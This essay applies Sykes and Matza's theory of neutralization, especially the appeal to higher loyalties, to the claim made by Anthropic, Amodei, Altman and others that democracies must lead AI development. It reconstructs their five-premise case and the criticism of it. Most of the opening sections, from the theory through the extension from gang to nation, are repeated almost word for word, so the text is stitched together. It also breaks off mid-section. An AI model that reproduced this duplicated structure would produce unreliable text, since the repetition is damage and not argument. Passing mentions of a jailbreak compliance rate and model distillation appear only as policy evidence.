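# Appeals to higher loyalties in claims that democracies must lead AI development

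## What Sykes and Matza meant by an appeal to higher loyalties

Governments and AI companies in the United States often argue that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in artificial intelligence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its May policy paper *2028* (2026) that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Kumari reported that September in *AI slow down* (2026) that President Trump opposes any slowing of American AI because he does not want to lose the lead over China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a more careful pace but still thinks that democracies must keep their lead.

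Some people who argue this way also think the technology is very dangerous. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning of casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, counts humans losing control of AI systems among the major risks.

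Most people accept a norm against exposing others to grave danger, especially without their consent. A developer who says that democracies must lead AI development may be correctly pointing to an exception to that norm, or may be setting the norm aside while still believing in it. Criminologists have studied the second possibility since the 1950s, in teenagers who steal cars and fight in gangs.

### Why people break rules they believe in

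In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza doubted a leading theory of juvenile delinquency, which they associated with the sociologist Albert Cohen. It held that delinquents belong to a subculture whose values are the reverse of respectable society's, so that a boy who steals thinks stealing is right. But many delinquents seem to feel guilt or shame when caught, and they often admire honest people. They also choose their victims with some care and follow maxims such as not stealing from friends, which would be strange if they thought theft a virtue. And they grow up dependent on parents and teachers who condemn what they do, so they can hardly avoid absorbing some of that condemnation. Sykes and Matza cautioned that much of the evidence about guilt was clinical or impressionistic.

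To explain why delinquents break rules they mostly accept, Sykes and Matza began by observing that norms seldom bind under all conditions. They called norms "qualified guides for action", which apply or fail to apply depending on the time, place, persons and circumstances. Their main example is killing in war. A soldier may kill an enemy in combat, but the ordinary prohibition applies again once the enemy is captured. The criminal law is similarly flexible, since it accepts pleas such as self-defense, necessity and insanity.

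On this account, delinquents stretch such defenses further than anyone else would, relying on justifications that they find valid but the legal system and society at large do not. Everyone claims exceptions to norms, but delinquents claim ones that the people around them refuse to grant.

Sykes and Matza thought that people can rationalize a deed before they do it, as well as afterward to ward off blame, and that doing so beforehand helps to make the deed possible. A boy who has his justification ready has already deflected the disapproval of his conscience and his neighbors, so he can break a rule he is still committed to "without serious damage to his self image". Sykes and Matza called these justifications techniques of neutralization.

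### The five techniques

They sorted the techniques into five types and gave each a slogan:

- **Denial of responsibility.** The delinquent blames forces beyond his control, such as unloving parents or a slum neighborhood ("I didn't mean it").
- **Denial of injury.** He holds that nobody came to real harm, as when he calls car theft "borrowing" ("I didn't really hurt anybody").
- **Denial of the victim.** He sees the harm as deserved, or hardly thinks of the victim at all because the victim is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction ("They had it coming to them").
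- **Condemnation of the condemners.** He changes the subject to the motives and failings of those who disapprove ("Everybody's picking on me").
- **Appeal to higher loyalties.** He puts the demands of a small group he belongs to above the demands of the larger society ("I didn't do it for myself").

Someone who appeals to higher loyalties can concede more than someone who uses the other techniques. He can admit that he acted freely, that he did harm, that the victim was innocent and that his critics mean well, and claim only that another loyalty mattered more.

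Sykes and Matza had small groups in mind: a pair of siblings, a gang, a circle of friends. The loyalty is "higher" in the eyes of the person who feels it, even though the group is smaller than the society whose rule he breaks. He need not reject that rule. He may see himself as caught in a dilemma that he must, unfortunately, resolve by breaking the law. In Sykes and Matza's words, he gives precedence to "other norms, held to be more pressing or involving a higher loyalty".

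Sykes and Matza argued that the dilemma arises only for someone who accepts both the law and the claims of friendship. A boy who cared nothing for the law would feel no conflict when a friend asked him to lie to the police, and neither would a boy who felt no loyalty to the friend. They drew on work by Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby, who had studied how people choose between the claims of friendship and general social obligations, and had suggested that some people consistently lean one way and some the other. The delinquent who resolves the conflict by saying that he must "always help a buddy" is making a choice familiar to law-abiding people. Sykes and Matza thought he differed from them only in how far he would go out of loyalty, "a matter of degree rather than of kind".

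All this was a hypothesis in 1957. Sykes and Matza called the empirical research "scattered and fragmentary". They did not think the techniques always work, since many delinquents use them and still feel guilty.

### Conviction, and four marks of the appeal

Not everyone who breaks a rule for the sake of a group is neutralizing. Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents who thought their acts morally correct would respond to capture with indignation or a sense of martyrdom rather than shame. The third footnote of their paper gives examples of people who do respond this way because they fully believe that what they do is right: Jehovah's Witnesses, early Christian sects, conscientious objectors during the two World Wars, and nationalist movements in colonial areas.

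The nationalists break colonial law on behalf of their group, but they see nothing wrong in defying the colonial power, so they have no guilt to neutralize. Justifying a crime by loyalty to a nation is therefore an appeal to higher loyalties only if the person still accepts the rule he breaks.

Sykes and Matza did not offer a checklist for the appeal, but their text supports one with four marks:

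1. The person affirms the norm that he breaks. He does not say that it is foolish or that it binds only other people.
2. He gives another norm precedence over it on this occasion, and presents the choice as a dilemma.
3. The norm that wins expresses loyalty to a group he belongs to, and this group is smaller than the society whose norm loses.
4. He disclaims private benefit. He did it for the others.

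Some of the marks have stronger support than others. Affirming the broken norm and giving another one precedence come directly from the account of the dilemma, and the smaller group is part of the definition. The disclaimer of private benefit rests on the slogan and on a remark that the delinquent sees himself as acting on behalf of his group. The account does not require the disclaimer to be true. A gang member who takes a share of the money from a robbery can still believe he did it for the gang, though a listener may want to know about his share before accepting the plea.

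A person in an honest dilemma could also show all four marks. One example is a witness who believes in telling the truth in court but lies to protect a brother from an unjust sentence, and gains nothing by it. Sykes and Matza describe what a justification does for the person who uses it, and leave open whether it is true. Finding the marks in an argument is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but does not refute it.

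### How later researchers divided the technique

Researchers after 1957 added many techniques to the original five, often with overlapping names. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort gathered 1,251 different neutralizations from the literature on crime, psychology, business ethics and management, and sorted them into four categories, twelve techniques and sixty subtechniques. As a check, they asked nine academics and practitioners to classify 30 of the examples. The panel chose the same technique as Kaptein and van Helvoort in 93% of cases and the same subtechnique in 85%, which is respectable agreement with so many subtechniques to choose from, though the panel was small.

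Sykes and Matza's appeal to higher loyalties falls under a broader technique, "appealing to another norm". People who use it acknowledge that the norm they break is relevant but point to one they hold more important. They may invoke a higher goal ("It's for the greater good"), the expectations of other people, including their own group, or a legal or moral right. They may also plead good intentions or say that they had nothing to gain. The 1957 account combined loyalty to the group with the claim of having nothing to gain, but here they are separate moves, and a speaker can make either without the other.

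Kaptein and van Helvoort classify separately two arguments that people easily confuse with an appeal to higher loyalties. The first is that somebody else would do the deed anyway, and do it worse. They class this as relativizing the violation, because the speaker compares his wrong with a greater one and appeals to no other norm. The second is the false dilemma, in which a person claims to face two conflicting options when more are available or the two do not really conflict. They class this as blaming the circumstances. The distinction is useful because the appeal to higher loyalties depends on a dilemma, and a person can feel torn between two duties without having checked whether he could meet both.

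The order of the techniques also matters, because each step down the list leaves the speaker less room to retreat before he has to admit guilt. Someone who appeals to another norm has logically given up disputing the facts. If his appeal fails, he can still say that his offense was minor, that circumstances forced him or that he could not help himself. Kaptein and van Helvoort left it to later research to determine whether people really move through the list in this way.

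Unlike the 1957 paper, they use "neutralization" and "rationalization" interchangeably, so their definition no longer requires the justification to come before the act. They also assume more often than Sykes and Matza did that the justification is bad. They write of self-deception and recommend convincing people who negate a norm that the norm is decisive. This may be good advice for a manager who has caught an employee cheating, but when two serious norms conflict, it assumes in advance which one should prevail. The more modest 1957 version suits the argument about democracies and AI better.

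### From the gang to the nation

In Sykes and Matza's 1957 account, the larger society was the law-abiding world of parents, schools and police, and the smaller group was the gang. On that scale the nation is part of the larger society, so loyalty to it could hardly count as the narrow loyalty that leads a boy to break the law. But if the larger society is humanity, the nation becomes the smaller group, and a citizen who puts its safety above everyone else's is in roughly the same position as the gang member.

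Others had already applied the techniques of neutralization to states. Brian Martin, reviewing *States of Denial* by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, notes that governments, like individuals, can use all five. *Adjusting to Genocide* (Alvarez, 1997) applied them to the Holocaust, whose perpetrators acted in the name of a nation. The argument for a democratic lead in AI shares none of that crime's purpose. The precedent shows only that the theory can cover loyalty to a nation as well as to a gang.

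Extending the idea from gangs to nations creates a difficulty. The gang member's plea fails because the society around him rejects it, and this rejection is part of what makes it a neutralization. A plea on behalf of the nation will often succeed at home, where voters and courts may approve of it. Killing in war, Sykes and Matza's example of an accepted exception to a norm, is such a case. Whether a plea for the nation is a neutralization therefore depends on whose rejection counts. If only the nation's own rejection counts, there may be no deviance to neutralize. If humanity's rejection counts, there is no court or police to decide the matter, so one has to work out what people in other countries could reasonably accept.

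I don't think this defeats the extension, because Sykes and Matza were concerned with conscience as much as with outside disapproval.

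## What Sykes and Matza meant by an appeal to higher loyalties

Governments and AI companies in the United States often argue that democracies have to stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in artificial intelligence. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, states: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (September 2026) that President Trump opposes any slowing of American AI because he does not want to lose the lead over China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a more careful pace but still thinks that democracies must keep their lead.

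Some people who argue this way also think the technology is very dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in only four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning about casualties "potentially in the millions or more". According to Kumari, Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, counts humans losing control of AI systems among the major risks.

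Most people accept a norm against exposing others to grave danger, especially without their consent. A developer who justifies such a risk by saying that democracies must lead AI development may be pointing to a real exception to the norm, or may be setting the norm aside while still believing in it. Criminologists have studied the second possibility since the 1950s, in teenagers who steal cars and fight in gangs.

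### Why people break rules they believe in

In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza doubted a leading theory of juvenile delinquency, which they associated with the sociologist Albert Cohen. It held that delinquents belong to a subculture whose values invert those of respectable society, so that a boy who steals thinks stealing is right. But many delinquents seem to feel guilt or shame when caught, and they often admire honest people. They also choose their victims with some care and follow maxims such as not stealing from friends, which would be strange if they thought theft a virtue. And they grow up dependent on parents and teachers who condemn what they do, so they can hardly avoid absorbing some of the condemnation. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt was clinical or impressionistic, and urged caution.

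Sykes and Matza's explanation of why delinquents break rules they mostly accept starts from the fact that norms seldom bind under all conditions. They called norms "qualified guides for action", which apply or fail to apply depending on the time, the place, the persons and the circumstances. Their main example is killing in war, where a soldier may kill an enemy in combat but not after capturing him. The criminal law is also flexible, since it accepts pleas such as self-defense, necessity and insanity.

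On this account, delinquents extend such defenses further than the law does. Everyone claims exceptions to norms, but delinquents rely on justifications that they consider valid and that the legal system and society at large do not.

Sykes and Matza thought that a rationalization, usually seen as a way to ward off blame after a deed, can also come before it and help to make it possible. A boy who has his justification ready has deflected the disapproval of his conscience and his neighbors in advance, and can break a rule he is still committed to "without serious damage to his self image". Sykes and Matza called justifications that work like this techniques of neutralization.

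### The five techniques

They sorted the techniques into five types, and closed their account with a slogan for each:

- Denial of responsibility: the delinquent blames forces beyond his control, such as unloving parents or a slum neighborhood ("I didn't mean it").
- Denial of injury: he holds that nobody came to real harm, as when he calls car theft "borrowing" ("I didn't really hurt anybody").
- Denial of the victim: he sees the harm as deserved, or hardly thinks of the victim at all because the victim is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction ("They had it coming to them").
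- Condemnation of the condemners: he changes the subject to the motives and failings of those who disapprove ("Everybody's picking on me").
- Appeal to higher loyalties: he puts the demands of a small group he belongs to above the demands of the larger society ("I didn't do it for myself").

Someone who appeals to higher loyalties can admit more than someone who uses one of the other techniques. He can admit that he acted freely, that he did harm, that the victim was innocent and that his critics mean well. He says only that something else mattered more.

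The groups Sykes and Matza had in mind were small: a pair of siblings, a gang, a circle of friends. The person considers his loyalty to the group "higher" even though the group is smaller than the society whose rule he breaks. He need not reject that rule. He may see himself as caught in a dilemma that he must, unfortunately, resolve by breaking the law. In their words, he gives precedence to "other norms, held to be more pressing or involving a higher loyalty".

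They insisted that the dilemma arises only for someone who accepts both norms. A boy whose friend asks him to lie to the police feels a conflict only if he cares about both the law and the friend. Sykes and Matza drew on work by Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby, who had studied how people choose between the claims of friendship and general social obligations, and had suggested that people differ in which they tend to favor. The delinquent who resolves the conflict by saying that he must "always help a buddy" is making a choice familiar to law-abiding people. Sykes and Matza thought that if he was unusual, it was in how far he let loyalty justify his actions, which is "a matter of degree rather than of kind".

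This was a hypothesis in 1957, and Sykes and Matza called the empirical research "scattered and fragmentary". They did not think the techniques always work, since many delinquents use them and still feel guilty.

### Conviction, and four marks of the appeal

Not everyone who breaks a rule for the sake of a group is neutralizing. Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents who really thought their acts morally correct would respond to capture with indignation or a sense of martyrdom, not guilt or shame. The third footnote of their paper gives examples of people who do respond this way because they fully believe that what they do is right: Jehovah's Witnesses, early Christian sects, conscientious objectors during the two World Wars, and nationalist movements in colonial areas.

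The nationalists act for a group and break the law of a larger order on its behalf. But they don't need neutralization, because they see no wrong in defying the colonial power and so feel no guilt about it. Loyalty to a nation is therefore not enough to make a justification an appeal to higher loyalties. It also matters whether the person still accepts the rule he breaks.

Sykes and Matza did not offer a checklist for the appeal, but their text supports one with four marks:

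1. The person affirms the norm that he breaks. He does not say that it is foolish or that it binds only other people.
2. He gives another norm precedence over it on this occasion, and presents the choice as a dilemma.
3. The norm that wins expresses loyalty to a group he belongs to, and this group is smaller than the society whose norm loses.
4. He disclaims private benefit. He did it for the others.

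Some of the marks have stronger support than others. Affirming the broken norm and giving another norm precedence come directly from the account of the dilemma, and the smaller group is part of the definition. The disclaimer of private benefit rests on the slogan and a remark that the delinquent sees himself as acting on behalf of his group. Sykes and Matza do not require the disclaimer to be true. A gang member who takes his share of a robbery can still believe he did it for the gang.

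A person in an honest dilemma could also show all four marks. For example, a witness who believes in telling the truth in court might lie to protect a brother from an unjust sentence and gain nothing by it. Sykes and Matza describe what a justification does for the person who uses it, but leave open whether it is true. Finding the marks in an argument is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but does not refute it.

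### How later researchers divided the technique

Researchers after 1957 added many techniques to the original five, often with overlapping names. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, by Kaptein and van Helvoort, sorts 1,251 different neutralizations from the literature on crime, psychology, business ethics and management into four categories, twelve techniques and sixty subtechniques. As a check, Kaptein and van Helvoort asked nine academics and practitioners to classify 30 of the examples. The panel chose the same technique as the researchers in 93% of cases and the same subtechnique in 85%. That is respectable agreement with so many subtechniques to choose from, though the panel was small.

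Sykes and Matza's appeal to higher loyalties falls under a broader technique, "appealing to another norm". People who use it acknowledge that the norm they break is relevant but point to one they consider more important. They may invoke a higher goal ("It's for the greater good"), what other people expect of them, including their own group, or a legal or moral right. They may also plead good intentions or say that they had nothing to gain. In this classification, loyalty to the group and having nothing to gain are separate claims, and a speaker can make either without the other.

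Kaptein and van Helvoort classify separately some arguments that people easily confuse with an appeal to higher loyalties. One is that somebody else would do the deed anyway, and do it worse. They class this as a way of relativizing the violation, because the speaker compares his wrong with a greater one and appeals to no other norm. Another is the false dilemma, in which a person claims to face two conflicting options when more are available or the two do not conflict. They treat it as a way of blaming the circumstances. Distinguishing the false dilemma is useful because an appeal to higher loyalties depends on a dilemma, and a person can feel torn between two duties without having checked whether he could meet both.

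The techniques are also ordered so that each step down the list leaves the speaker less room to retreat before he has to admit guilt. Someone who appeals to another norm has implicitly given up disputing the facts. If his appeal fails, he can still say that his offense was minor, that circumstances forced him or that he could not help himself. Kaptein and van Helvoort left it to later research to establish whether people really move through the list this way.

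Their approach differs from the 1957 paper in two ways. They use "neutralization" and "rationalization" interchangeably, so their definition no longer requires the justification to come before the act. They also assume more readily that the justification is bad. They write of self-deception, and recommend answering people who negate a norm by convincing them that the norm is decisive. That may be good advice for a manager who has caught an employee cheating, but when two serious norms conflict, it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. The more modest 1957 version suits the argument about democracies and AI better.

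### From the gang to the nation

In Sykes and Matza's 1957 paper, the larger society was the law-abiding world of parents, schools and police, and the smaller group was the gang. On that scale the nation is part of the larger society, so loyalty to it could hardly count as the narrow loyalty that leads a boy to break the law. But if the larger society is humanity, the nation becomes the smaller group, and a citizen who puts its safety above everyone else's is in roughly the same position as the gang member.

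Others had already applied the techniques to governments and nations. Brian Martin, reviewing *States of Denial* by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, notes that governments as well as individuals can use all five. Alvarez (1997), in *Adjusting to Genocide*, applied them to the Holocaust, a crime that its perpetrators committed in the name of a nation. The argument for a democratic lead in AI does not share that crime's purpose. The precedent shows only that a nation can take the place of the gang in the theory.

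Applying the idea to nations creates a difficulty. A gang member's plea fails because the society around him rejects it, and this rejection is part of what makes the plea a neutralization. A plea on behalf of the nation will often succeed at home, where voters and courts may approve of it. Killing in war, the original example of a norm with an accepted exception, is one such case. It is then unclear whose rejection counts. There may be no deviance to neutralize if the nation judges its own conduct. Humanity as a whole has no police and few courts to deliver its judgment, so using it as the standard means working out what people in other countries could reasonably accept.

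This weakens the extension without defeating it, because Sykes and Matza cared about conscience as much as about outside disapproval. People in democracies do not generally think that the norm against endangering strangers stops at the border, so an engineer who holds it still has a norm to neutralize even if domestic law permits the work. The theory applies more easily to engineers and executives than to the company, which has no conscience or self-image in the ordinary sense. A company's public statements matter here mainly because they supply justifications that people inside it can use.

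The smaller group is also harder to identify here than in the gang example. "Democracies" are a bloc of nations, and the speaker may say that their lead is also good for people outside the bloc. Anthropic, for example, writes that the transition to powerful AI is less likely to go well under authoritarian leadership, even for those regimes' own citizens. A person who sincerely acts for humanity as a whole is not showing loyalty to a smaller group. In Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, that person would be invoking a higher goal. How well the theory fits the argument therefore depends on whose interests the speaker is actually counting.

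## The case that democracies must lead in AI

Anthropic and Dario Amodei have made the fullest case that democracies must lead in AI, in three texts from 2026: Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January), Anthropic's *2028* (May), and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June). Both think AI is very dangerous, so their case can't depend on it being harmless.

All three texts defend the claim that democracies, and so their AI companies, must stay ahead of authoritarian states in advanced AI (the "democratic-lead claim"). A lead is the gap, in months or computing power, between the best AI of one country or bloc and that of its rival. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028.

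### The argument in five premises

None of the three texts sets the argument out formally, but together they support this reconstruction:

1. Advanced AI will soon decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. AI frees repressive governments from their dependence on human enforcers.
3. The political system that leads in AI will set the rules and norms for everyone's use of it.
4. If democracies alone stopped building advanced AI, authoritarian states would carry on.
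5. A clear lead makes safety affordable and strengthens the hand of democracies in negotiation, while a neck-and-neck race does the opposite.

The conclusion is that democracies should keep building advanced AI and stay well ahead. The premises about power, repression and norms are reasons to care who leads. The premise about stopping rules out the simplest alternative, and the premise about safety is a response to the worry that staying ahead requires recklessness.

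The argument also requires that building this technology at home be less dangerous than letting an authoritarian state build it first, a premise its proponents seldom state. Someone could accept all five numbered premises and still reject the conclusion if they thought the technology was likely enough to kill everyone no matter who built it.

### Power

Amodei calls the AI he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the June essay he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research. He thinks a nation three years behind such an adversary in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

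The advantage might also grow. Developers increasingly use AI models to help build the next ones, so a country with better models can improve them faster. Anthropic adds that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If this feedback loop is strong enough, the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate the world. Amodei wrote in January that an authoritarian country must not get into this loop first.

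One objection is that nuclear weapons already protect large countries from conquest. Amodei replies in the same essay that he isn't sure deterrence would survive powerful AI, which might find ways to locate missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

There is good evidence that AI matters to armies. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a Chinese doctrine of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI would help launch precision strikes on an enemy's command systems. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together, helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in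 all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

This shows that being first can matter, at least in cyberattack and defense, but not that a lead of a year or two would let one country dominate another, as the strongest form of the premise requires. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. He accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but thinks the rest of the argument is mostly asserted without being demonstrated.

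### Repression without enforcers

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, some of whom will refuse orders that are bad enough. In January Amodei listed four tools that could remove this check. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, they are swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance, AI advisers on strategy ("a kind of 'virtual Bismarck'"), and propaganda tailored to each person over years.

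A government with these tools might be almost impossible to overthrow. Amodei thinks a balance of power between countries would not solve the problem, because each government could still use its AI against its own population. In his worst case, an authoritarian state rules much of the world and AI makes its rule very hard to end.

Anthropic's main evidence comes from Xinjiang, a region in western China where the authorities have imposed draconian policies on ethnic minorities. Security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and Anthropic argues that this allowed repression on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. The case supports the premise about repression by showing that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is willing to use such tools and that the tools let each officer do much more. But human agencies still ran the system,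 so the case is only suggestive evidence that AI could replace officers.

The premise also supports a lead less than it first seems to. In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, China gets capabilities similar to America's in 2029 or 2030. People in Xinjiang would then face the new tools a year or two later than they otherwise would. A lead does more for people outside China, because it might protect them from coercion by a stronger Chinese state. To help people inside China, democracies would have to use the extra time to gain something more, such as an agreement or a change in China itself. Amodei argues that a coalition with a commanding position could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

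### Rules and norms

Anthropic argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for developing and using it, and that this responsibility should rest with elected governments. A large lead for American models would help partly by giving democracies a year or more to decide how to handle each new capability before China has it.

The rest of the case concerns trade. In Anthropic's worse scenario, Chinese companies sell cheap, slightly inferior models to poorer countries and run them in data centers built by Huawei and Alibaba, which gives the CCP influence over those markets. Anthropic therefore treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate contests from building the best model, and thinks a country could win them with the second-best model.

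Sam Altman relies on this premise more than Amodei does. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (July 2026) describes the choice he sees: either the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. He believes that technology carries its makers' values and that exporting American AI is therefore a security measure.

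China and the United States seem to want different things from the same product. According to Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, China worries that AI will give a sheltered population too much real information, while Americans worry about fake information. Anthropic says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. This supports the premise that a leading country's practices spread, though those autocrats presumably already wanted to stifle dissent and bought the means to do it.

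The premise also assumes that the norms of the leading democracies would be good for everybody else. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about withholding chips from China but doubts this assumption. He thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on other nations.

### If democracies stopped alone

In January Amodei argued that nobody can stop AI development or even slow it substantially. He said the method for building AI is simple enough that if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in every democracy stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

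Even critics accept much of this. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Anthropic's evidence is mostly about motive, namely that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and wants to be the leading AI power. This makes it likely that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone. It is weaker evidence of whether China would accept limits that bound both countries.

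Amodei is generally skeptical of such agreements, with a partial exception for biological weapons, since even dictators don't want terrorists to have them. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Beijing objects to how Amodei describes the contest. After he restated it in September as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*.

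On its own, this premise amounts to the argument that somebody else would do it anyway, which isn't an appeal to loyalty. It becomes part of such an appeal only when combined with the claim that it would be worse for the speaker's own side, or for the world, if China did it.

### How a lead could pay for safety

The premise about safety separates Amodei and Anthropic from people who simply want to go faster. In January, Amodei argued that refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies would slow them down by a few years, and that democracies could "spend" those years building AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

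A lead gives a company extra time for safety work only if it comes from slowing the rival. A company that gets a year ahead by skipping a year of testing gains no time for safety unless it then stops to do the testing.

Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them carefully, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, partly because that would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

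To show what is at stake, Anthropic cites several facts about the safety practices of Chinese developers:

- As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any results of safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, meaning a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. American reference models complied with 8%.
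- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models.
- Chinese companies often release their models as open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and strip out the safeguards.

Most of this supports the premise about norms, since it suggests that an AI frontier led by Chinese companies would currently be less careful. The gap of 94% to 8% is large, but it measures whether models refuse malicious users, not whether humans would keep control of a very capable system. Publishing few evaluations is also weaker evidence of carelessness than running few would be.

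None of this evidence shows that American companies become more careful when they are further ahead. Anthropic supports that claim by reasoning about incentives. The reasoning is plausible, but American developers also compete with one another, and a lead over China does not reduce that competition. Amodei recognized this problem in January and proposed addressing it with industry standards and regulation that apply to all companies in the democracies.

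### Where the 12 to 24 months would come from

Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were at least several months ahead, though it considered this uncertain. It believes that the lead in computing power is much larger. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4% of that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

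Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close in spite of this by smuggling American chips, renting time on them in data centers abroad, and distilling American models. US export law doesn't cover renting because it regulates the sale of chips, not their remote use. In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one, and Anthropic says Chinese companies opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs. Chhabra (2025) also argued to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that distillation lets Chinese labs compensate for their shortage of computing power.

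Anthropic argues that if policymakers closed both routes, the gap in computing power would become a gap in the models themselves. It treats 2026 as an opportunity that may not last. Each step is open to dispute, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven of the paper's assumptions, beginning with the idea that the decisive actions must come within the next two years.

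### Holding a lead, or racing

Racing means developing AI mainly to get there before a rival, with less caution as a result. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects an ongoing contest, and its proposals to tighten export controls and deter distillation would slow China without requiring American developers to speed up.

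But the paper also calls for faster adoption of AI in democracies, praises the American effort to sell AI abroad, and ends with the hope that democracies are "winning in 2028". In the June essay, Amodei also wants more than a head start. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and build AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses together. His position is best described as wanting democracies to win the contest, and to hold their lead by obstructing the rival.

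The investor Marc Andreessen also made the case for a democratic lead, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports. He treats the danger from China as a reason to regulate less, while Amodei argues that a lead would allow more regulation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a position closer to Amodei's in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage and feared for the survival of the free world. But he also valued a healthy lead because democracies could give up part of it if they needed time to make AI safe.

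The American government has mostly adopted the language of racing. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and described a contest for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. The plan also promotes the export of American AI technology, which Anthropic cites with approval. Amodei objects when people use this kind of argument to justify selling chips to China, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

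Altman combines the two versions. In his 2024 op-ed *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, he called for security measures to ensure that "our coalition maintains the lead". The Next Web reports that his program in 2026 still depends mainly on scale: more data centers, more power to run them, and getting American AI to allied countries before an authoritarian version arrives. The Next Web notes that this program also describes OpenAI's market.

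Altman also uses "democratic" to describe AI that many people can use and control. Sharma's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* reports that at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Altman warned against concentrated control of a technology that might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* quotes his criticism of people so frightened of the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

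The two senses of "democratic" can conflict. OpenAI has released open-weight models that developers in both allied countries and China can run themselves. Anthropic wants the most powerful models to stay with a few accountable companies in democratic countries, which is democratic in the sense that elected governments could oversee them.

### A nation, a system or everyone

People who argue that democracies must lead in AI speak for at least three groups, often in the same text. Anthropic says its mission is for humanity to come safely through the transition to powerful AI. It also wants to protect "the national security interests of the US and other democracies", and it wants America to stay ahead.

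When the higher loyalty is to the nation, the case rests mainly on the premise about power. Americans have reason to prefer an American lead even if a Chinese lead would be no worse for the world. This is ordinary partiality, giving more weight to the interests of one's own people than to those of others, and it is closest to the loyalty Sykes and Matza described. The same partiality would give Chinese citizens an equally good reason to want a Chinese lead.

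The case for democracy as a political system doesn't depend on the speaker's country. In November 2026, Amodei answered critics who accused him of wanting to hand authority to AI by writing that defenders of autocracy have argued since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he said, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or safety, and he thought the same argument ruled out government by AI (his reply is in Spanish in Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea*, 2026). On this view, democracies should lead because they have a right to govern that autocracies lack, even if autocracies get better results.

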